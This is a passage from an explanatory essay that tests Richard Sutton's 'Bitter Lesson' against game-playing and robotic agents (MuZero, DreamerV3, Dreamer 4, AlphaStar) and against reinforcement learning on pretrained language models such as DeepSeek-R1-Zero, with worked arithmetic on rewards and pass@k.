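Sutton was more cautious in his 2019 essay than in his later statements. He wrote that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to". When he spoke to Patel, he said "always" instead of "tend to". He suggested that this happens because people become locked into using human knowledge, though he said he was speculating.

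AlphaGo fits this explanation badly because its developers were not locked in to using human games. The games helped DeepMind produce the first program that could beat a champion, but the laboratory dropped them when it had something better, and published a version without them 19 months later.

Sutton's cases also can't show how often general methods win. He says he is reviewing some of the most prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson, so the general method won in every one. He doesn't count the projects where built-in knowledge stayed useful or where more computation failed to help.

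The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two studies that provide broader evidence, at least for some fields. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and found "strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. The other found that in reinforcement learning itself, general methods of stabilising training did much better than improvements designed specifically for RL. Neither study tests whether a system that starts from human data ends up worse than one that starts without it.

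The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods have kept winning but asks which kinds of problem this is true for. Sutton doesn't claim to have answered that question. He told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and doesn't necessarily apply to the next 70.

### What Go supplies

Learning from scratch is unusually easy in Go, partly because the rules can be programmed exactly. AlphaGo Zero's search could therefore try hundreds of variations before each move and compute each resulting position correctly. A doctor, by contrast, can't test hundreds of treatments on copies of a patient. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he could think of hardly any system that had learned its own model of the world and then planned with it. DeepMind's later program MuZero is a partial exception.

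The rules of Go also determine who has won. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins, so the network can learn from its first practice games. A language model with random weights would get no such signal from its first attempts. Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right level, since a program that plays itself is never hopelessly outmatched.

Computers can also play practice games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played millions within weeks. A million hour-long games played one after another would take 114 years. Where each attempt is slow or expensive, a system that already makes sensible attempts saves a great deal of time, even if starting from human knowledge later leaves it slightly weaker.

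### The human design that remains

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems still contain a lot of human thought. Sutton had written that modern vision networks keep only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Brooks answered that convolution is itself a human design. It applies the same small detector across the whole image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately that a cat in one corner is the same kind of thing as a cat in another. He thought that making a network learn this would take many times more computation.

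The argument also applies to AlphaGo Zero. Its designers gave it a convolutional network, supplied the rules of Go and chose the search procedure. Sutton can reply that he wants people to design the methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to the system. But he also writes that researchers shouldn't build in ideas about space or symmetry, and convolution builds in an idea about space. Later work partly supports him. In 2020 researchers at Google found that transformers, which have much less of this structure, could match or beat convolutional networks at recognising images if they were first trained on enough images.

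Brooks also argued that the total cost matters. He reported that some computer designers thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to 20 years. He also contrasted the 2,500 watts used by a self-driving car's computers with the 20 watts used by the brain. But computing power for AI has grown very quickly since then, largely because companies have bought far more processors. This fits both Sutton's prediction about what would work and Brooks's warning that only very large companies could afford it.

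One commenter on Brooks's post made the useful suggestion that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The symmetry of the Go board passes this test because it holds in every position. Human opening moves would fail it if the program could never abandon them. AlphaGo Master could abandon them, and its later games contained moves that were not in its human examples.

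Brooks's complaint about training data supports Sutton on one point. Brooks wrote that people who assemble and label huge training sets are building in knowledge just as surely as if they wrote it into the program. By that standard, language models contain far more human knowledge than any system in Sutton's essay, as Sutton says. But they are also far more general than the systems that won at chess and Go, so building in human knowledge has not yet done the harm Sutton expects.

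## What learning from scratch has achieved outside board games

In Go, a program can have the exact rules, and every game ends with a result. Video games and robots are a harder test because the learner receives only screen images or sensor readings, has no rules for searching ahead, and may act for a long time before it scores anything.

A system learns from scratch if it starts with random weights and uses no human demonstrations or text, but people still provide a great deal else. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an agent called DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any recordings of human play. It had a simulator in which it could practise in 64 copies of the game at once. The game reset to a new world whenever the player died or 30 minutes had passed. The researchers wrote the reward, which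 the agent received for reaching 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. They also chose the possible actions, some of which craft an item directly, whereas a person has to use the game's menus. Other researchers add a curriculum, a series of tasks that get gradually harder. DreamerV3 had none, but its milestones partly served the same purpose.

### Atari, and a game where the score stayed at zero

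DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. In 29 of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equal to about ten and a half years of continuous play, which took 12 hours on 40 of Google's AI processors. A version that reused its old experience more heavily had a median of 731% with only 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play.

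MuZero failed completely in some games, which the median does not show. It scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games, and in two of those, Skiing and Solaris, it did worse than random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the tester scored 4,753 points and MuZero scored zero.

In that game the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. If the first reward required just ten particular choices in a row from Atari's 18 actions, random play would make them about once in 3.6 trillion tries. Until the agent finds a reward, temporal-difference learning has nothing to spread back to earlier situations. Two older agents with no world model scored between 2,000 and 2,500 points, so MuZero's ability to plan evidently didn't help it explore.

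Agent57, another DeepMind system, beat the human benchmark in all 57 games in 2020. It received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and learned when to favour exploring over scoring. It still used no human demonstrations, so learning from scratch could succeed even at Montezuma's Revenge. But this required the extra reward as well as more practice, and Agent57 used tens of billions of frames.

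### How MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero searched through possible moves by applying the rules of the game. MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model that has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the last 32 Atari frames, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes any hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the future reward.

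Before acting, MuZero runs much the same search as AlphaZero, but inside this model. Suppose one line of play consists of two actions. The model predicts no points for the first and 10 for the second, and estimates the value of the state after them as 50. With a discount factor of 0.997, the line is worth 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7. If another line is worth 40, the search will tend to explore the first line more. In Atari, MuZero tries 50 such lines before choosing an action.

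To train the model, the program gives it the observations at the start of a stretch of real play and the next five actions the agent took. The program then compares the predicted rewards with the points the agent received, the predicted values with the returns that followed, and the predicted action probabilities with the proportions from the search. It adjusts the weights of all three parts together to reduce the errors.

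This training doesn't require the hidden state to look like the screen, so the model can ignore a moving background that never affects the score, which saves a lot of work. The disadvantage is that a model of this kind has almost nothing to learn from when the agent receives no rewards, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

In Go, the learned model was as good as the real rules for planning. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength, and it matched a program using the true rules even when both searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, planning during play mattered much less. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulated lines of play per move, and MuZero played well even when it chose the move its network initially rated best, without looking ahead. Search helped more during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same kind of network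 on Ms. Pac-Man without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player must collect wood, craft a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second, and the world is different every time.

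In 2022, OpenAI's VPT (video pretraining) used human play as the starting point for a Minecraft agent. OpenAI paid contractors to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a network to infer a player's inputs from video alone. That network labelled a huge collection of YouTube videos, which a second network learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then improved the second network until it could find diamonds and sometimes craft a diamond pickaxe. When OpenAI tried the same reinforcement learning from random weights, the agent made almost no progress.

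DreamerV3 did learn to find diamonds from scratch. All ten of its training runs found at least one within 100 million steps, while none of the other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested found any. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play (the paper reports about 100). Each run took nine days on one graphics processor, while VPT took nine days on 720. The figures aren't quite comparable, because VPT had to craft items with the mouse, as a person does.

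By the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of its episodes. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Keyon Vafa, who led the tests of Manhattan directions, told Scientific American (2025) that the results across many different tasks were "fantastic". In the same article, Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, named a bigger target: killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature.

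### How DreamerV3 practises in its imagination

DreamerV3 also learns a world model, but it learns to predict images as well as rewards. An encoder compresses each image from the game into a short code. A network with a memory takes the codes and actions so far and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder is trained to rebuild the image from this information, so the code has to preserve what was on the screen.

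The agent can practise without the game by using its world model. It starts from a situation in its stored experience and chooses an action. The world model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again, for about 15 steps. A value function estimates the reward after that. Actions that lead to more reward than the value function estimated become more likely, and the others less likely. Meanwhile the agent keeps playing the real game, which provides new experience for correcting the world model.

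Fifteen steps is three-quarters of a second in Minecraft, so the agent never imagines the whole route to a diamond. It relies on the value function to account for later rewards, but that function gives little weight to distant ones. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. At the start of an episode, the agent is in effect learning to get wood because wood itself earns a point. The 12 milestones are therefore substantial human help, although training with them still meets the definition of learning from scratch.

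DreamerV3 also supports Sutton's claim that an agent can learn its model from everything it observes. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues turned off different learning signals for the world model. The agent's performance depended mainly on learning to rebuild its observations and much less on predicting rewards and values. They suggest that later versions could therefore be pretrained on data without rewards, and their next system was.

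### Dreamer 4 learns from other people's play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went back to training on human recordings. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by VPT's contractors and did not play the game itself until its final test. Their reason for avoiding practice was robotics, where a half-trained agent can break things and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt.

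Training had three phases. First, the world model learned to predict the video, given what the player pressed. Next, the agent learned to imitate the players in passages where they completed one of 20 tasks, and to predict the reward for each task. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had learned by imitation. Current language models go through a similar sequence of prediction, imitation and reward.

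Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. The version of VPT trained without reinforcement learning had about a hundred times more data but rarely got beyond making sticks. But Dreamer 4 had a list of subtasks that specified its next goal. Its 0.7% isn't directly comparable to DreamerV3's 0.4%, because its episodes were twice as long and it had to use a mouse and keyboard.

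The most useful comparison for the starting-point claim is between agents that learned only by imitation. An agent that started from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and did better than one that started from random weights. An agent that started from Dreamer 4's world model did better still, although Gemma 3's pretraining had used far more data and computation. For this task, learning to predict what happens in Minecraft was better preparation than learning from text and images. That is roughly what Sutton would expect, but it is unsurprising that video of the same game is more useful than general knowledge, and pretraining on text and images still helped.

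The video showed other people playing, not the agent's own experience. In another test, Hafner and colleagues let the world model watch all 2,541 hours but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. On one measure of how accurately its predictions followed the actions, it got 85% of the improvement that came from having all the actions, and on another it got the full improvement. It also applied what it had learned to parts of the game where it had never seen the players' actions. The model could learn most of how this world works from video alone, and needed much less data with actions to connect its own controls to what it saw.

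### Learning a model and then planning with it

In 2019, MuZero learned a world model and planned with it, which is difficult to reconcile with Sutton's remark that hardly any system has done both. Silver and Sutton even cite MuZero where they describe planning with a world model.

It is harder to say whether DreamerV3 plans. It chooses its actions in the game "without lookahead planning" and uses its model only for practice. But Sutton's Dyna, a design from around 1990, also learned from imagined experience. Silver and Sutton describe Dyna as a way to plan, which would make DreamerV3 a planner too.

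Sutton may have meant something more demanding, such as one model of a large and varied world that an agent can use to plan a journey or a career. None of these systems has such a model. MuZero trained on predictions five steps ahead, DreamerV3 practised in predicted sequences of about 15 steps, and Dreamer 4's world model retains only the last 9.6 seconds. People attempted 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, but inventory items sometimes changed over time. The model could not support a plan that depended on how much iron the player had collected an hour earlier.

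### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players that usually lasts more than half an hour. OpenAI Five learned it without human games, by playing against itself for ten months, and beat the world champions in 2019. A reward given only for winning would have come very rarely, so OpenAI used a shaped reward, which added smaller rewards for things such as gold, kills and damage to enemy buildings. People set the size of these rewards, scripted some decisions, including which items to buy, and limited the match to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI Five learned from scratch by the strict definition, but its reward was based on a good deal of what people knew about winning.

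StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating close to a million human games rather than learning from scratch. It then improved in a league of agents that played each other, with a penalty for moving too far from human play. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server.

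DeepMind also tested smaller versions with parts of the method removed. The version without human data was far weaker than those that had it. Poor exploration is a plausible reason. A random player almost never produces a working economy and a sensible army, and a self-taught agent that finds one crude attack may never need to discover anything else. This comparison is better evidence for human data than the Go programs provide against it, because the versions with and without human data both learned by reinforcement. It doesn't show that learning from scratch would have failed with a better reward or much more practice, and the Dota 2 results suggest it might have succeeded.

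### Robots that practise in simulation

A physical robot can't practise faster than real time, so most work in robotics trains a policy in simulation and then transfers it to the robot. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while an ordinary solving program chose which faces to turn. The simulator never exactly matched the real friction or cube size, so OpenAI varied these properties over wide ranges and widened the ranges as the policy improved. A policy that works on thousands of slightly different simulated cubes has a good chance of working on a real one. Training took thousands of years of simulated practice. The hand solved the cube in 60% of trials with scrambles that take about 15 face turns to undo, and in 20% of trials with the hardest scrambles, which take 26.

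A stronger result came in 2023, when a drone trained in simulation at the University of Zurich won races against three champion human pilots. The researchers had corrected the simulator using data from real flights, as Javed says engineers always end up doing.

In 2022, a four-legged robot using an earlier version of Dreamer learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator, demonstrations or resets. This was possible because most of the practice took place in its learned world model. The result supports Sutton and Javed's view that an agent can learn its own simulator, at least for a simple skill with a reward that sensors can measure.

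### A learning rule found by machine

All of these agents used learning rules designed by people. DiscoRL, which Silver and others at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learns the rule as well. An agent makes predictions and chooses actions, and a second network takes the agent's experience as input and outputs targets for the predictions and the policy. Temporal-difference learning sets such targets by a fixed formula. Many agents learn games using the second network's targets, and training then adjusts that network so that the agents end up with more reward.

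The rule it found on the 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games, including MuZero's. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on other sets of games not used to find it. This is a good example of what *The Bitter Lesson* recommends, because computation replaced part of what researchers used to design by hand. The rule gave agents a way of learning new games, but they still had to learn each game separately.

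| System | From scratch? | Human help | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | Yes | Game score as reward | About 38 days of play per game | At least 75% of the tester's score in 29 of 49 Atari games |
| MuZero, 2019 | Yes | Game score as reward | About 10.5 years per game | Above the tester in 51 of 57 games, 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge |
| Agent57, 2020 | Yes | Added reward for exploring | Tens of billions of frames per game | Above the human benchmark in all 57 |
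| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Yes | Shaped reward, some scripts, fewer characters | Ten months of self-play | Beat the Dota 2 world champions |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | No | Close to a million human games | 44 days of league play | Above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players |
| VPT, 2022 | No | Contractors' recordings and YouTube videos | Practice in the game after imitation | Found diamonds and crafted diamond pickaxes |
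| DreamerV3, 2023 | Yes | 12 milestones, simpler controls | 100 million steps | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | No | 2,541 hours of recorded play, 20 labelled tasks | None in the game itself | Diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |
| OpenAI's robot hand, 2019 | Yes, for the movements | A solver chose the turns | Thousands of simulated years | Solved 20% of the hardest scrambles |
| DiscoRL, 2025 | Yes | Design of the search for a rule | Many agents' play in 57 Atari games | Beat hand-designed rules on Atari |

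### Why these agents stayed in their games

Silver and Sutton argue that such agents have failed to reach the real world because simulations have closed tasks and exact rewards. In Minecraft, a program can easily check whether a player has a diamond, but nobody has written a check for whether a house is pleasant to live in. Most of what people ask of an assistant is similarly hard to check. Even for the diamond, DreamerV3 needed 11 intermediate checks, which its designers could write only because people had already worked out the steps to a diamond.

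Their diagnosis leaves out the time it takes to gain experience and the harm done by mistakes along the way. MuZero could play one Atari game for the equivalent of ten years because an emulator runs fast and losing a game does no harm. An agent that learned a job from real customers at that rate would lose them all long before it became competent. World models reduce the amount of real practice needed, as the walking robot shows, but an agent still has to see enough of the world to build an accurate model.

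The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, which Patel put to Sutton in 2025. MuZero was a general method, but it trained a separate, specialized network for each game. Ord wondered whether this was a design choice or a limit of the method, because a reward may carry too little information for an agent to learn more than one thing at a time.

Sutton answered that DeepMind hadn't set out to make one agent for all the games. He said a person lives in one world, and chess and Atari are different states of that world. That adequately answers the question of principle, and DreamerV3 weakens the worry that reward provides too little information, since most of what shapes its world model comes from images and very little from reward. But DreamerV3 isn't a general agent. It handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but it started each one with random weights, so nothing it learned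 in one task could help it in the next.

When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown the kind of transfer a general agent would need, Sutton replied, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere", and said the same of the rest of deep learning. Dreamer 4 uses one network for its 20 tasks, but they are all steps towards getting a diamond, and it learned them from people who already knew how to get one.

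## The defence of pretraining as a starting point

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds from other people's play, and defenders of language models think an agent working in the wider world will need other people's text for much the same reason. They agree that experience will supply most of what future systems learn. Putting their view to Sutton, Patel described pretraining as a prior that gives a model "the opportunity to get answers right some of the time", so that reinforcement learning has some successes to build on. The argument is mostly about how an agent gets those first successes.

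### Finding the first success

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step offers 100 options, and the agent gets a reward only if all ten choices are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. At a billion attempts a second, its first success would take about 3,000 years on average.

Now suppose the agent has a prior that picks each step correctly half the time. It succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.62. The agent still fails 99.9% of the time, but it now succeeds often enough to learn. Progress then speeds up. If learning from the early successes raises the chance of a correct step from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent succeeds about once in 165 attempts, and at 0.8 it succeeds about once in nine.

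The first success matters so much because the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), only compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Each attempt i gets a score, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0/ε = 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, but that penalty contains no information about how to solve the problem.

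With a success rate of 1 in 1,024, about 1.5% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. With a rate of 1 in 10²⁰, practically none ever will. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that pretrained models have this problem too, because they learn nothing from problems they cannot yet solve. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are especially scarce when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

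This arithmetic holds only if the reward is all-or-nothing. If a program could check each step separately, the random agent would need at most 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in all. DreamerV3 received rewards for intermediate milestones in Minecraft, and an agent could also start with one-step tasks and move on to longer ones. A prior is therefore one way to get the first success. Without it, an agent needs something else, such as intermediate checks or easier tasks, and nobody has built either for most of the work people give language models.

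A prior is also more useful when trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel at which the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described controlling the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. An RL agent could in principle learn the job, but one mistake could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, said he would expect RL to work well where experiments are fast and almost free, as in Go. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that RL suits tasks where an agent can learn from small mistakes. Even an agent that needs only 1,024 attempts would be unsuitable for the magnets, because a single mistake could do so much damage.

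### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Even if a model needs some prior, it is a separate question how much human help it needs after that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experiment in which the company applied RL directly to its base model, V3-Base. It skipped supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, the usual step between pretraining and RL, because the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model explored.

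The resulting model, R1-Zero, received almost no guidance on how to reason. A short template specified one pair of tags for its reasoning and another for its answer. Half of the reward was for following this format and half was for a correct answer. A program checked each answer by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running it against tests. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

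Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step in its reasoning.

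R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without human examples of long reasoning. But its name, which recalls AlphaGo Zero, is a little misleading. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, while R1-Zero started with a base model that had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and could already solve about one AIME problem in six. If it had the same chance of solving each training problem, about 93% of its first groups of 16 answers would have included a correct one.

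DeepSeek then reintroduced some human material. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at general writing. DeepSeek began training the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, and later added more supervised fine-tuning and rewards based on human preferences. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance. Sutton could fairly cite this small, measured drop as evidence that making a system think in a human way can weaken it, though users who want to follow the reasoning may gladly accept the drop.

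### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still relied on people to choose its problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025), from a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University, removed that help. One language model both invents short programming exercises and tries to solve them. In one kind of exercise, it gets a program and an input and has to predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that would produce it. In the third, it gets examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program. A computer runs the code to check the answers.

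The model earns a reward for setting exercises that are hard but possible. If it solves an exercise in two of eight attempts, its reward for setting that exercise is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If it always fails or always succeeds, the reward is zero. The model also learns nothing from its answers under GRPO in those cases, so the rule steers it towards problems it can learn from. The researchers reported that its average score on mathematics and programming tests was higher than that of similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

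The "zero" refers to the data for the RL stage. The model had already learned to program from human code during pretraining, and a network with random weights couldn't have written a valid exercise. *Absolute Zero* therefore supports the data claim, since the later learning came from the model's own activity, but it doesn't support the claim that pretraining is the wrong place to start. People also chose the programming language and the three kinds of exercise. Still, the paper weakens one of Patel's concessions to Sutton. In his later reflections, Patel wrote that even the RL stage depends on people, because they build the environments to teach the skills they have picked.

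### How much a reward can teach

R1-Zero learned a great deal from surprisingly little information. A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a pass-or-fail result is 1 bit when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, and about 0.01 bits when p is 1/1,024. A learner that almost always fails gets almost no information from each failure, because it could have predicted it.

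Patel pointed out that an attempt at a hard problem may run to tens of thousands of tokens and earn only one such reward. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes RL far less efficient than pretraining, where every token gives the model something to learn from. Karpathy, in his own interview with Patel, compared learning through RL to "sucking supervision through a straw". He added that the signal is also noisy, because if a solution takes several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer, the algorithm makes those wrong turns more likely too.

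R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training (10,400 × 32 × 16). If each answer earned one bit for correctness and another for format, all the rewards would fit in about 1.3 megabytes. A base model with an average loss of 2 bits per token gets that much information from about 5 million tokens of text, a tiny part of its training data. Much of the information in text is about details such as which synonym a writer chose, so the two kinds of bit aren't equally useful. Even so, it seems more likely that 1.3 megabytes of rewards taught R1-Zero to make better use of mathematics it had already been trained on than that they taught it the mathematics itself.

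AlphaGo Zero shows why this argument isn't enough on its own: reward limits what an agent can learn only if the agent has nothing else to learn from. Its games also ended in a single win or loss, but its search supplied a detailed target for every move, so it learned much more from each game than the result alone could teach it.

Sutton's agent would also learn by predicting the consequences of its actions. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to train it on everything it reads and sees while it works. Patel had heard from researchers that the simplest way of doing this doesn't work well.

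Patel also argued that imitation is RL with a very short horizon, because the model guesses one token and gets a reward for how well it guessed. This plays down an important difference. If the model only received a score for its guess, a wrong guess would leave tens of thousands of other tokens to try, whereas pretraining shows it the right token immediately. The difference supports Patel's wider case, because it is one reason pretraining is such a fast way to acquire a prior.

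### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens them

If rewards mainly select from what a model can already do, then RL may never give it abilities that its base model lacks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

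RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. (For programming and images, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.) On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. Distillation, in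 which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new solutions.

With enough attempts, a model can guess a numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. In programming, a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution. They therefore claim that the base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

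Nvidia researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the usual RL runs were too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They kept the run stable by penalising the model for drifting from a reference copy and regularly replacing that copy with a newer one. On some puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model did well. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In some mathematics tasks where it was already strong, training still narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model had also already been trained beyond a base model, on R1's written reasoning.

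The 2026 experiment by Cai and colleagues partly explains both results. They measured pass@256 for five models of 7 or 8 billion weights on two years of the AIME and a set of 500 mathematics problems. Ordinary RL lowered the average score by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then tried a different method over three rounds. In each round, they picked ten problems that a model could solve only after dozens of attempts and ten that it generally couldn't solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then used RL on a wider set. The final average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the starting models. Two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, so the contrast between the methods matters more than the exact figure.

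This result fits the defenders' argument about first successes well. Ordinary RL had nothing to reinforce on the hardest problems, and a few examples to imitate made some of them solvable. But the result is also awkward for anyone who expects RL with verifiable rewards to take a language model far past its starting point unaided, because the models improved when they had a better source to copy.

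The line between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones is less clear for long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step task within a few thousand attempts, so by the pass@k measure it already has the ability. Its chance of completing a 100-step task made of the same kind of steps is about 1 in 10³⁰. If RL raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model will complete the 100-step task 37% of the time. RL has only sharpened each step, but the model can now do something its base model could never have done in practice. All three studies tested models far smaller than those behind the mathematical proofs of 2026, so they can't show how much RL contributed to those proofs.

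### How much of the training is RL

If the data claim is right, most of a system's learning will come from experience, but there are few figures on how much of today's training relies on it. Preference tuning and RL took about 8% of Olmo 3's training. DeepSeek put the RL run for R1-Zero at about 101,000 GPU-hours, under 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used for its base model. By contrast, at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much computation as pretraining, but the chart had no numbers.

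Even if training were split equally between pretraining and RL, a model would not necessarily learn as much from RL, because each attempt provides so little information. Based on the open models' figures, learning from experience is still a small part of training. If xAI's chart is accurate, that share can grow very quickly, as both Sutton and his critics expect.

### Two uses of fossil fuel

After his interview with Sutton, Patel borrowed a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had likened pretraining data to fossil fuel. There is only one internet, just as there is a limited amount of oil. Patel argued that a fuel can be necessary even if it eventually runs out. People could not have gone directly from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, because making solar panels required industry that was built using coal and oil. In the same way, training on human text could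 make it possible to build the first systems that learn without it.

Silver uses the image to argue for moving on from human data. He sees that data as a fuel that gave the field a shortcut, and experience as a renewable fuel, because an agent can always produce more of it. The two men agree that the supply of human data is finite and that something else will eventually replace it. They disagree about whether to keep using it while developing the replacement.

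Patel's solar-panel analogy fails on the point in dispute. A solar panel works equally well whether coal or sunlight powered the factory that made it, but a network pretrained on human text begins all its later learning from the weights it learned from that text. If those weights make some discoveries harder, the system will keep that disadvantage, and the analogy doesn't account for this. His comparison with boiling milk that will be served cold has the same weakness, because the milk cools down.

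Patel concedes to Sutton that people or AI systems will probably find a method that learns everything from scratch, and that it will probably beat the best systems trained before it. If language models reach general intelligence first, he expects that their successors will almost certainly follow Sutton's design. But AlphaGo was already superhuman when AlphaGo Zero overtook it. Patel concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful, and that it stops helping much once there is enough computation.

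### A helpful prior or a trap

Sutton agrees that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but says that researchers get locked into it. He told Sequoia Capital that people with "an affection for existing human knowledge" wanted it to win, and so played down learning. This is a claim about how researchers behave, and it fits some laboratories better than others. DeepSeek dropped human reasoning examples as soon as it suspected they were limiting its models. But a company that earns billions from language models has obvious reasons not to start again from random weights.

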